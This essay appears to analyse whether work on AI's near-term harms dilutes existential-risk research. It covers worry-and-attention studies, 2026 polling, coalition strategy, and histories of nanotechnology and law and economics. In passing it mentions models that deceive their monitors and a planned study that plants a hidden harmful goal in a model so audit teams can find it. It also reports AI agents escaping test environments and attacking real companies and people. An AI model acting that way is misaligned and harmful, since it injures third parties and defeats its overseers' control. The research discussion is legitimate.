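| Securing and monitoring AI agents, investigating incidents | Much | Fairly firm for models slightly beyond today's, weak for models that can deceive their monitors |
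| Winning outside auditors access to unreleased models | Much | Moderate, since the rules must cover internal use |
| Interpretability for explaining or debugging products | Anywhere from none to much | Weak |
| Human studies of flattery and over-reliance | A little, perhaps more for debate | Moderate |
| Training chatbots to be agreeable and inoffensive | Little, possibly negative | Moderate |
| Testing particular products for bias | Almost none against takeover, a little if harms accumulate | Fairly firm on takeover, weak on accumulation |

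Security comes first because companies already use the same measures against both hackers and their own models. Interpretability is harder to judge because specialists disagree about it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the surge of interest in reverse-engineering models "misguided", and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of that work, according to Transformer. For bias tests, the benchmark results support only the claim that such work adds something scaling doesn't.

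The mix of work therefore affects the result more than the number of newcomers does. In the earlier model's main example, 380 people work on near-term harms. If a quarter of them do work worth 0.3 times as much as direct work, a quarter do work worth 0.1 times as much and the rest contribute nothing, the average t is 0.1, as the example assumed, and they add the equivalent of 38 researchers. If half did the work worth 0.3, a quarter did the work worth 0.1 and a quarter contributed nothing, they would add about 67.

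Researchers could test these guesses by training a model to have a hidden harmful goal, as some already do to study misalignment, and giving it to several teams that don't know what the goal is. All the teams would have the same time and access, but some would use methods from bias audits or product security and others would use methods from alignment research. Comparing how often each team found the goal would show which methods transfer, and repeating the exercise with stronger models would show whether those methods stop working as models improve.

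## Whether public and political attention is a fixed quantity

Research on present harms could weaken existential-risk work, even without drawing researchers away from it, if stories about biased software and harmful chatbots pushed extinction out of the news and off lawmakers' agendas. During the 2023 dispute, researchers on present harms made the reverse complaint, that talk of extinction drew attention away from the harms they studied. Both arguments assume that the public has a fixed amount of concern about AI.

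Public attention does not directly increase research effort, although it may later bring in recruits, donors or government money. These effects are probably slow, because a few donors pay for most existential-risk work and a shortage of supervisors limits how many recruits can start. The research could therefore carry on as before if the public lost interest for a year, and it might gain no researchers even if existential risk dominated the news.

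### Two theories of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so someone who becomes more worried about one threat becomes less worried about others. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a parent alarmed by what a chatbot told their child will worry less about human extinction.

The rival theory is affect generalisation, in which worry about one threat spreads to others, or "worry begets worry" (Sisco, 2020). *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* adds the possibility that people under pressure deliberately give lower priority to a slow-moving danger for a while. They would then do less about it even though they had not run out of worry.

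Worry about one threat seems more likely to spread to another when the two have a common source. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that explaining a new way in which something is frightening rarely makes people less afraid of its other aspects, and often makes them more afraid. The parent in the example may conclude that a company that can't make a chatbot safe for children shouldn't build anything more powerful. The essay accepts that focus can be limited, especially in politics.

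### Tests in climate research

Most tests of the finite pool hypothesis have looked at climate change, and early results gave it some support. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews studies which found that concern about the climate fell in Britain and the United States during the recession that began in 2008. The COVID-19 pandemic then gave researchers a much larger shock to study.

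Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, people rated climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, ratings of its seriousness for "you and your family" fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent COVID-19.

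People's conversations did change. In about 124 million tweets from the UK, the proportion containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. Tweets containing "covid" made up 1.5 per cent of the total, so even if people had posted all of them in addition to their usual tweets, climate's share would have fallen only to 0.143 per cent. People must therefore have tweeted about the climate less often, unless the total more than doubled for other reasons. The pandemic wasn't the only possible cause, since the earlier period included mass climate protests that lockdown made impossible.

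In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, found a similar split in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change didn't. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

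Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, analyzed Twitter data from 2019 to 2021 and reached a different conclusion. As COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, climate tweets became less frequent and expressed less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh took this as support for the finite pool of worry. But tweets are a poor measure of what the public feels. If the angriest climate campaigners switched to tweeting about the pandemic, the remaining climate tweets would be calmer even if nobody's worry about climate change had changed.

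Błaszczyk and Dyczek studied a more severe threat, war. In their autumn 2023 survey of 2,014 Ukrainians, 56 per cent of people whose lives the war had changed completely were highly concerned about climate-related weather, compared with 44 per cent of those it had affected least. The difference remained after they adjusted for age, sex and region. However, they surveyed people only once, so anxious people may simply have given high answers to both questions.

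| Study | New threat | Attention to climate | Worry about climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evensen and colleagues | COVID-19, UK | Share of tweets fell by 56% | Almost unchanged |
| Sisco and colleagues | COVID-19, US, Italy and China | Fell | Did not fall |
| Smirnov and Hsieh | COVID-19, Twitter | Fell | Less fear and anger in tweets |
| Błaszczyk and Dyczek | War in Ukraine | Not measured | Higher among those hit hardest |

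The fall in attention is the more troubling result for people who fear dilution, because governments tend to act on problems that people are discussing. But no near-term harm from AI has disrupted public life as much as COVID-19, which closed schools and filled hospitals. The pandemic also had little to do with the climate, while a story about one AI harm may remind readers of another.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

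Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest experiments on AI itself. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) tests the complaint that talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms. The three online experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

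Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this "capability" question mixed up probability and severity, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment asked all three questions.

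The table shows how ratings in the group that read about existential risk differed from those in the group that read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so some would have looked significant by chance, and the adjusted p-values correct for this. An adjusted value below 0.05 is the usual standard for a real effect.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
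|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
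| Immediate risks, likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing it. Seven of the ten comparisons measured concern about immediate risks. That concern rose in six of the seven, but only the result from the first experiment is firm. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* presents the study as showing that existential warnings clearly increase concern about immediate risks, which is a stronger claim than these estimates support.

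The study's title understates the one decrease it found. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment did not replicate this result. Its estimate was +0.11, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which is compatible with only a small decrease. The unweighted average of the two estimates is −0.16. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans who read a few headlines, but reading about extinction could still make present harms seem slightly less serious.

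Participants in the experiments also had no reason to choose between risks, since they could give every one the top score. Politicians do have to choose, because a committee can't use the same afternoon for hearings on both deepfakes and rogue AI. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two experiments, but their article concentrates on the ratings. The result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but it leaves open what happens to institutions, funding and regulation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its review of the evidence. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

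Dilution would run in the other direction, with attention to present harms reducing concern about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi did not report a test of this, although they had the groups needed for one, because some participants read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. The article plots those ratings but does not estimate how they differ from the control group's. The data are public, so someone could calculate the difference in an afternoon.

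The effect may not be the same in both directions. On average, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, so a few headlines about extinction may have had little chance of changing their minds about deepfakes. Belief in existential risk may be less settled. Headlines about job losses might make the idea of dangerous AI more believable, or might persuade readers that the real dangers are ordinary ones.

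### Five kinds of evidence from 2023

Participants in an experiment see headlines for a few minutes, but the extinction warnings of spring 2023 continued for months. Late that year, an AI governance worker who felt closer to the existential-risk side collected five kinds of evidence on whether the warnings had set back work on near-term harms.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks, and Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The British summit that November focused more on existential risk, which was related to the subjects of three of its four discussions of risk. Its organisers said that existing international processes and national governments could deal better with present harms. President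 Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so neither cause benefited from it for long.

Internet searches provided the most detailed evidence. The analysis covered 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright and several researchers and organisations known for work on present harms. It used a causal model in which general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in each topic. After allowing for general interest, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with these changes:

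| Search topic | Change in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

The interval included zero for ten of the 14 topics. Searches rose for two of the other four and fell for two, so the results fit neither general distraction nor general reinforcement. "Copyright" is also a poor test because people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI.

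The analyst admitted that the causal model was wrong. It assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affects attention to both existential risk and the other topics. A single event, such as a newspaper profile that quotes both Bender and Yudkowsky, could easily break that assumption. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a related problem with the complaint itself, which is that talk of extinction and investment in AI both grew after ChatGPT appeared, and ChatGPT may have caused both increases.

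Follower counts and grants suggest that attention to near-term harms grew. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, all critics of the AI industry, gained Twitter followers unusually quickly during or soon after the wave of warnings. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. But foundations often decide on grants months in advance, so any loss of funding might not have appeared until later.

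The analyst was unconvinced by the last comparison, with environmentalism, where people sometimes say that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from bird deaths or overfishing. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and arguably deserves more attention than it gets. Rich countries had mostly brought it under control before they began to worry about the climate, and poor countries never forgot it. Neither fact shows what would have happened without climate campaigns.

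All five kinds of evidence again concern how attention to existential risk affects attention to present harms. They make a large, immediate loss of attention to present harms unlikely. About attention to existential risk, they show only that searches for it soon fell. The analyst came to think the whole question unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of each risk would stop arguing about distraction. That is true of the argument between the camps, but it doesn't help a campaigner who already believes in both risks and has to decide which to talk about.

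### A British institute changes its name

Government bodies come closer to having a fixed quantity of attention, because they have a set number of staff and someone has to decide what those staff study. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

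The change dropped bias but added fraud and child abuse, which are also near-term harms, and it kept existential risk under the heading of security, so attention did not simply move from one camp to the other. In July 2025 the institute launched an international fund for alignment research, initially worth about £15 million, and by 2026 it was running the hacking tests in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations.

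A change in political attention could directly alter research effort here, because the institute employs researchers. It's much less clear that existential risk displaced bias as a concern. The government was promoting economic growth at the time, and an American administration hostile to much AI regulation had taken office weeks before its announcement. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said that security had been its focus from the start, in which case the renaming changed less than it seemed to.

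Words may matter more in Washington. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concerns from AI ethics have been "poisoning the well" for existential risk, so much so that the Trump administration and many in Congress came to dislike the word "safety". By its account, officials were willing to discuss extinction once someone had explained it, but the association with AI ethics made it hard to get a hearing. Albergotti had feared something similar a year earlier. If this is right, near-term work did reduce the attention existential risk received, but the essay's evidence consists only of impressions of Washington.

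### The surge of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the post had over 115 million views by 9 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #81* that public attention surged over the following days, and grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

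Polls soon found widespread fear of AI. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) on 16 September. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Many people were already worried before the resignation, so it may not account for these numbers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls from 2023 and 2025 in which around 60 per cent were concerned about losing control of AI. The questions and countries differ, so the figures can't be compared directly. Still, the surge may have been mostly in attention, with worry rising much less, which would match what Sisco and colleagues found when COVID-19 drew attention away from climate change.

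The proportion of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This comparison can't separate Coxon's effect from the effects of everything else that happened in those three years.

Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. If public worry were a fixed quantity, weeks of headlines about extinction should have reduced that figure. Asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found Americans worried about their jobs that month. None of these polls measured news coverage, so near-term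 harms could still have received less of it.

The months before the resignation are more relevant to dilution, because they show present events affecting attention to existential risk. Many people had warned of extinction for years without reaching a wide public. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that the public became more receptive during 2026, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and OpenAI's breakthrough in mathematics persuaded outsiders that AI mattered.

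If Lambert is right, harm that AI had already done prepared the public to take extinction seriously. The explanation is plausible, but it came within days of the event, and there is no way to know what would have happened in September without the summer's hacking. It also applies only to harms that resemble the feared catastrophe, such as a machine escaping a test and breaking into a company, and not to harms like a biased credit score. The summer's largest public protests were against something else, the data centres that AI runs on. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported them alongside an open letter calling for control over the pace of AI development, so the two kinds of concern were at least growing at the same time.

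Nobody has shown that the surge increased research on existential risk. Applications to training programmes may well have gone up, but the number of mentors would not have changed by October.

### The case for a broad coalition

Trippenbach and colleagues want to use near-term harms to win public support for action on extreme ones. They work for campaigning, communications and policy organisations, and they take existential risk seriously. They argue that politicians respond when the public cares strongly about an issue, but that lobbyists and officials otherwise decide, and technology companies have strong lobbies. Americans and Europeans favour regulating AI but rank AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

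Talking about extinction won't change that, in their view, for three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid progress sound implausible. They pay most attention to what affects their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The alternative is to campaign on harms people recognise. Once AI matters to voters, the argument goes, they will demand structural measures that also reduce extreme risks.

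Trippenbach and colleagues chose the harms by testing 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and ranked no higher than fourth in any age group the researchers describe.

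Because the method makes people choose between themes, it is a better guide to political priorities than ratings that let people worry about everything. But some theme has to come last, so the result cannot show that messages about jobs reduce concern about extinction. The test also did not involve anyone signing a real petition. Focus groups gave a reason to be cautious about jobs, the winning theme. People cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them with political action, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

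Search data offer some support from outside the survey. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters, summits and extinction warnings of 2023. They rose in late August 2025 after news of suicides linked to chatbots, so a present harm drew interest that the extinction warnings had not. A year later, however, Coxon's post reached an enormous audience with a plain warning of extinction. This weakens the claim that the public can't engage with extinction risk, although reading a post takes far less commitment than joining a campaign.

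No study has tested whether public concern about AI's near-term harms increases support for measures that reduce existential risk. Voters who want chatbots kept away from children may be satisfied with age checks and parental controls, which would not affect a model that a company uses only internally. An experiment could test this by having each participant read about harm to children, harm to jobs, extinction or nothing, and then asking how strongly they support outside audits of the most advanced models.

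### Whether anyone can steer it

The main objection to a coalition is that its founders would lose control of it. People who join because of jobs will elect leaders who care about jobs, and a movement with limited bargaining power will give up the demands that the fewest members share. Existential risk came last in the message test, so it would probably be among the first demands dropped.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a narrow campaign has a 5 per cent chance of passing a law against extreme risks. A broad campaign has a 30 per cent chance of passing some AI law, but negotiators may drop the provisions on extreme risks. The broad campaign does better only if those provisions have more than a one in six chance of surviving (0.05 ÷ 0.30). That chance must be higher still if passing a weak law lets politicians say they have dealt with AI.

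Events in September 2026 support the objection. Lambert writes that a growing public was bound to take AI safety seriously, but that nobody knew which views it would adopt. It adopted some of the most extreme ones after one researcher resigned, and no campaign had planned this. The shift helped those who worry about extinction, but they had no more control over it than the campaigners who had expected jobs and children to be the issues that drew the public in.

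A long list of harms can also weaken an argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* observes that opponents pick the least convincing item, attack it and ignore the rest. A coalition built around causes that one party favours could also widen the gap YouGov found between liberals and conservatives, which did not exist in 2023.

Remedies can conflict as well. Spreading control of AI among many companies guards against a concentration of power but makes it harder to stop any one of them from building something dangerous. According to the essay, such conflicts arise mostly between remedies for different extreme risks, and measures against everyday harms usually reduce the risk of extinction or have no effect on it. The essay's exception is quick fixes that work on today's models but would fail on stronger ones.

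Allies who only have to agree on a single measure need less direction than a movement that has to agree on a worldview. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about takeover could both campaign for that. They would still have to fight over what the standards cover, which could determine what research public attention leads to. Standards for the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, would give companies and governments a reason to fund work on controlling them. Standards limited to consumer products would mostly lead them to fund work on near-term harms.

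## What happened in other fields that grew quickly

Around 2000 the United States began spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on nanotechnology, but very little of the money went to the research programme that had made the word famous. People who fear that AI safety will be diluted could take this as a warning, because its founders also published bold forecasts before most established scientists took them seriously, and governments have since broadened the meaning of the field's name.

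### From Drexler's assemblers to a national initiative

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk about building things on a very small scale. K. Eric Drexler turned the idea into a programme. In a 1981 paper he argued that anyone who could design proteins could build molecular machines, then use them to make better ones that would build materials atom by atom. His 1986 book for general readers, *Engines of Creation*, described "assemblers", machines, no bigger than a protein, that could make almost any object. He also co-founded the Foresight Institute to promote the subject and wrote a technical textbook on it.

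*Will Small be Beautiful?*, by the historian McCray (2005), describes how Drexler's ideas helped win money for other people's research. Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1992, and its chairman, Al Gore, was enthusiastic. But many scientists complained that Drexler's vision broke basic physical laws and drew attention, and possibly funding, away from real laboratory work.

Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation, wanted a more sober programme. In 1991 he had a budget of about $3 million for research on making very small particles. By 1997 federal agencies were spending $115 million a year on nanotechnology, and in March 1999 Roco asked the White House for about $500 million. In June the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, told Congress that a "golden new era" was about to begin.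 Congress approved $465 million for the National Nanotechnology Initiative in autumn 2000, and annual spending was close to $1 billion by 2004.

The official definition of nanotechnology, based mainly on size, covered work at 1 to 100 nanometres that used the unusual properties of matter at that scale. A lot of chemistry and materials science already fitted it. Historians at UC Santa Barbara (2016) note that nanotechnology drew on people, organisations and methods that predated the initiative. Many of the newcomers had therefore mostly renamed the work they were already doing.

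The initiative's supporters still repeated Drexler's promises. In 1998 President Clinton's science adviser told Congress about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea that McCray traces to Drexler's writings. When McCray wrote in 2005, nanotechnology's main commercial products were stain-resistant trousers and improved cosmetics.

### Drexler's dispute with Smalley

In 2001 Smalley published two objections to assemblers. To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would need several tiny arms to hold the atoms involved. The arms would also be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to fit into the space ("fat fingers"), and the atoms they held would stick to them ("sticky fingers").

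Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. He pointed to the ribosome, a molecular machine that builds proteins in every living cell. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can make only a limited range of materials, which excludes steel and silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would need no water, because they would push reactive molecules together mechanically. The exchange ended in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Neither man could settle it with a working assembler, and each accused the other of endangering public support for research.

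By then, people feared assemblers as well as doubting that they could work. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that self-copying machines might destroy whole ecosystems and called for a halt to research. McCray found no direct evidence that the warning affected Congress's decision that summer. But Drexler later accused the initiative's leaders of neglecting molecular machines because public fear of them might threaten research funding. Companies also distanced themselves from his ideas. The New Atlantis, in an article sympathetic to Drexler, reports that Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, dismissed the ideas of Drexler and his supporters as "comic relief".

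Drexler's programme survived on a small scale. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) found that it had still not attracted significant funding or scientific attention, and that philanthropists had done most to keep it going. Its share of everything called nanotechnology had collapsed, but there is little sign that the amount of work on it fell, since there had never been much.

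### Why the founders lost out

Congress approved the initiative's first budget before the dispute with Smalley began, so the dispute can't explain why the initiative passed Drexler over. Scientists were hostile before the dispute, and Muehlhauser suggests the founders helped cause this. They sought publicity before doing much technical work and were dismissive of neighbouring sciences, and chemists reacted by shutting them out. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this mattered, and says doubts about whether assemblers were feasible may entirely explain the slow growth.

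He found the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of preserving people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. According to one of its supporters, specialists in low-temperature biology changed their societies' rules to exclude cryonicists and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people in half a century. The field stayed tiny even though no better-funded scientists took over the name "cryonics", so doubt and hostility can apparently keep a field small on their own.

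Newcomers displaced the established authorities in medical ethics, the case Muehlhauser studied most closely. American doctors had neglected the subject, and in 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in it. Philosophers and theologians, with perhaps $10–20 million from philanthropists and other funders, set up research centres, advised government commissions and wrote textbooks. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools required a course, and the only textbook available was the newcomers'. European medical societies had stayed in control of the subject, and newcomers did not take their authority from them.

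In nanotechnology, doubts about the science probably did the most damage, because they gave chemists a reason to be hostile and politicians a reason to prefer Roco's plan. The newcomers took the name and the public money but hardly any of Drexler's researchers. They may also have reduced his chances of later support, because a politician who liked the idea of nanotechnology could now vote for the initiative and consider the matter dealt with.

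AI safety could lose public money in the same way if officials define "safety" too broadly. Its founders are otherwise in a stronger position than Drexler was. Donors who care about existential risk expect to give more than a billion dollars in 2026, whereas Drexler had no comparable backer. AI agents have already escaped from test environments and attacked real companies, so sceptics can examine real incidents, which they never could with assemblers. The greater danger may come from employers. An AI company can redirect its safety team within weeks, whereas Roco needed several years and an act of Congress to establish his version of nanotechnology.

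### How law and economics grew

Law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, also attracted many people who did not share its founders' outlook, but its original project flourished. Muehlhauser's account of it follows a 2008 history by the political scientist Steven Teles.

Law and economics began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, among scholars who favoured free markets. The economist Friedrich Hayek arranged for a foundation to pay for one of them, Aaron Director, to come to Chicago. The field's early members found easy problems to work on. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled that he got tenure for pointing out to bankruptcy scholars that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

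Henry Manne, a legal scholar, did more than anyone to spread law and economics. He raised money for several-week seminars that taught economics to law professors, and later ran similar ones for federal judges. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended. He also set up a fellowship for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows became academics. In the 1980s the conservative John M. Olin Foundation began paying for programmes at leading law schools, which put pressure on rival schools to follow. Between 1985 and 1989 it and similar foundations gave at least $4.45 million. Teles considers law and economics the most successful intellectual movement in American law of the previous thirty years.

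Many of the people who joined law and economics were left-leaning or just wanted law to rely more on evidence. The field still leans right, so broadening did not defeat the founders' politics either. One likely reason is that the field's name referred to a method. A left-wing professor who took it up had to learn the economics, and then usually applied the founders' approach to a new part of the law. A chemist, by contrast, could join nanotechnology without using any of Drexler's work.

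This is one case, taken mostly from one book, and nobody knows how a narrower field would have done. This field also had rich allies. Muehlhauser argues that free-market ideas in general spread largely because they benefited large companies and wealthy people, who paid to promote them. The same strategy may fail for ideas that don't benefit anyone with money.

For AI safety, the comparison suggests teaching newcomers methods and worrying less about their motives. Someone who learns to run debate experiments because they want to reduce fraud still improves debate. This approach works less well for theoretical alignment research, which offers fewer of the quick results that rewarded young law professors.

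Support from companies is also less dependable than support from Olin was. The first law firms in the conservative legal movement relied on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever government intervention was profitable. After a critical report in 1980, the movement's funders moved their money to organisations that depended less on business. AI companies likewise have much stronger reasons to pay for methods that make their products reliable than for research that might delay a release.

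### Whether new ideas struggle in large fields

Flint's argument that noise crowds out deep work should apply to any science that grows large. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, tested a similar idea using 1.8 billion citations among about 90 million papers, published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. They expected that overloaded readers would judge new papers by their relation to famous ones, and that when many ideas arrived at once, competition would stop any of them from gaining a following.

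They measured how much the ranking of a subject's 50 most-cited papers changed from one year to the next, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the order stayed the same. They also used a disruption score, which is positive if later papers tend to cite a paper without citing the earlier work it drew on. A positive score suggests that the paper replaced that earlier work. The last column below is calculated from their estimates.

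| Papers a year in the subject | Correlation between one year's top 50 and the next | Papers with a positive disruption score | Papers among the most disruptive 5% | Implied number of highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | – | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The share of highly disruptive papers falls by a factor of about 15 between the smallest and largest subjects in the table, but the number of these papers rises almost sevenfold. The returns to growth still shrink sharply. The first 1,000 papers include 88 highly disruptive ones, while growing from 10,000 papers to 100,000 adds only 240.

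Citations also become more concentrated as a field grows. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. Even experienced researchers cited famous papers more often as their field grew, so newcomers with narrow reading were not the only cause.

Chu and Evans found an effect of size even after allowing for the passage of time, but they say that their analysis can't rule out other causes. Fields usually grow as they mature, and a mature field may have fewer basic questions left to answer. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. If papers in large fields have longer reference lists, for example, disruption scores would fall even if the ideas were just as original.

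AI safety is still near the small end of this range, with 1,282 conference papers in 2025 by Silva and Oduro's count. But safety researchers share reviewers and readers with the rest of AI, one of the ten largest fields in Chu and Evans's data. Any growth should add to the crowding, though papers on fairness probably add less than other safety papers.

The slow process of gathering citations may matter less where researchers read each other's work online within days and companies can adopt a method at once. In a 2021 blog post on the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)*, the writer expects new tools that a small laboratory can easily check to spread quickly even in large fields, and gives deep learning as an example. Theories spread less easily. In AI safety, this difference would favour techniques that work on current models over ideas about systems that don't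 yet exist.

### The cost of changing a scientist's topic

Both conversion and drift require people to change what they study. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated what it takes to get biomedical scientists to do this. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually lets scientists propose their own projects, but it sometimes sets aside $2–3 million and calls for proposals on a narrow topic, such as children's brain tumours. Myers used software to score how closely each scientist's earlier papers matched each call. Of about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, roughly one in 1,800 led to an application.

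Scientists were more likely to apply when a call was close to their past work or offered more money, but closeness mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 per cent of scientists closest to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The NIH would have to offer a scientist about four times as much expected funding to move them one standard deviation further from their past work. An early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small change. In Myers's example, for a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus.

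Myers (2019) estimated in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a summary for a general audience, that shifting a scientist's research direction by 30 per cent would take about $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides. He also found that winning a targeted grant changed what scientists published, but that the effect faded after four to five years.

These figures may be too high. NIH staff told Myers that they use such calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, often on topics that scientists already avoid. Some of what he measured as the cost of switching topics may therefore reflect dislike of the new topic. Targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, which Myers thinks may more than make up for the extra expense.

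If switching is equally hard in both directions, making it harder reduces both conversion and drift. In the main example of the earlier model, 400 newcomers raised existential-risk work from 400 units to 458. With no conversion or drift, it would have risen to 440. In the example with few converts and a lot of drift, the work fell to 371, but it would have risen to 420 if nobody had switched. Making switching harder therefore slightly lowers the total for a field that attracts converts, but protects one that is losing people. If nobody switched, the newcomers would matter only through the value of their own work and their effect on everyone's output.

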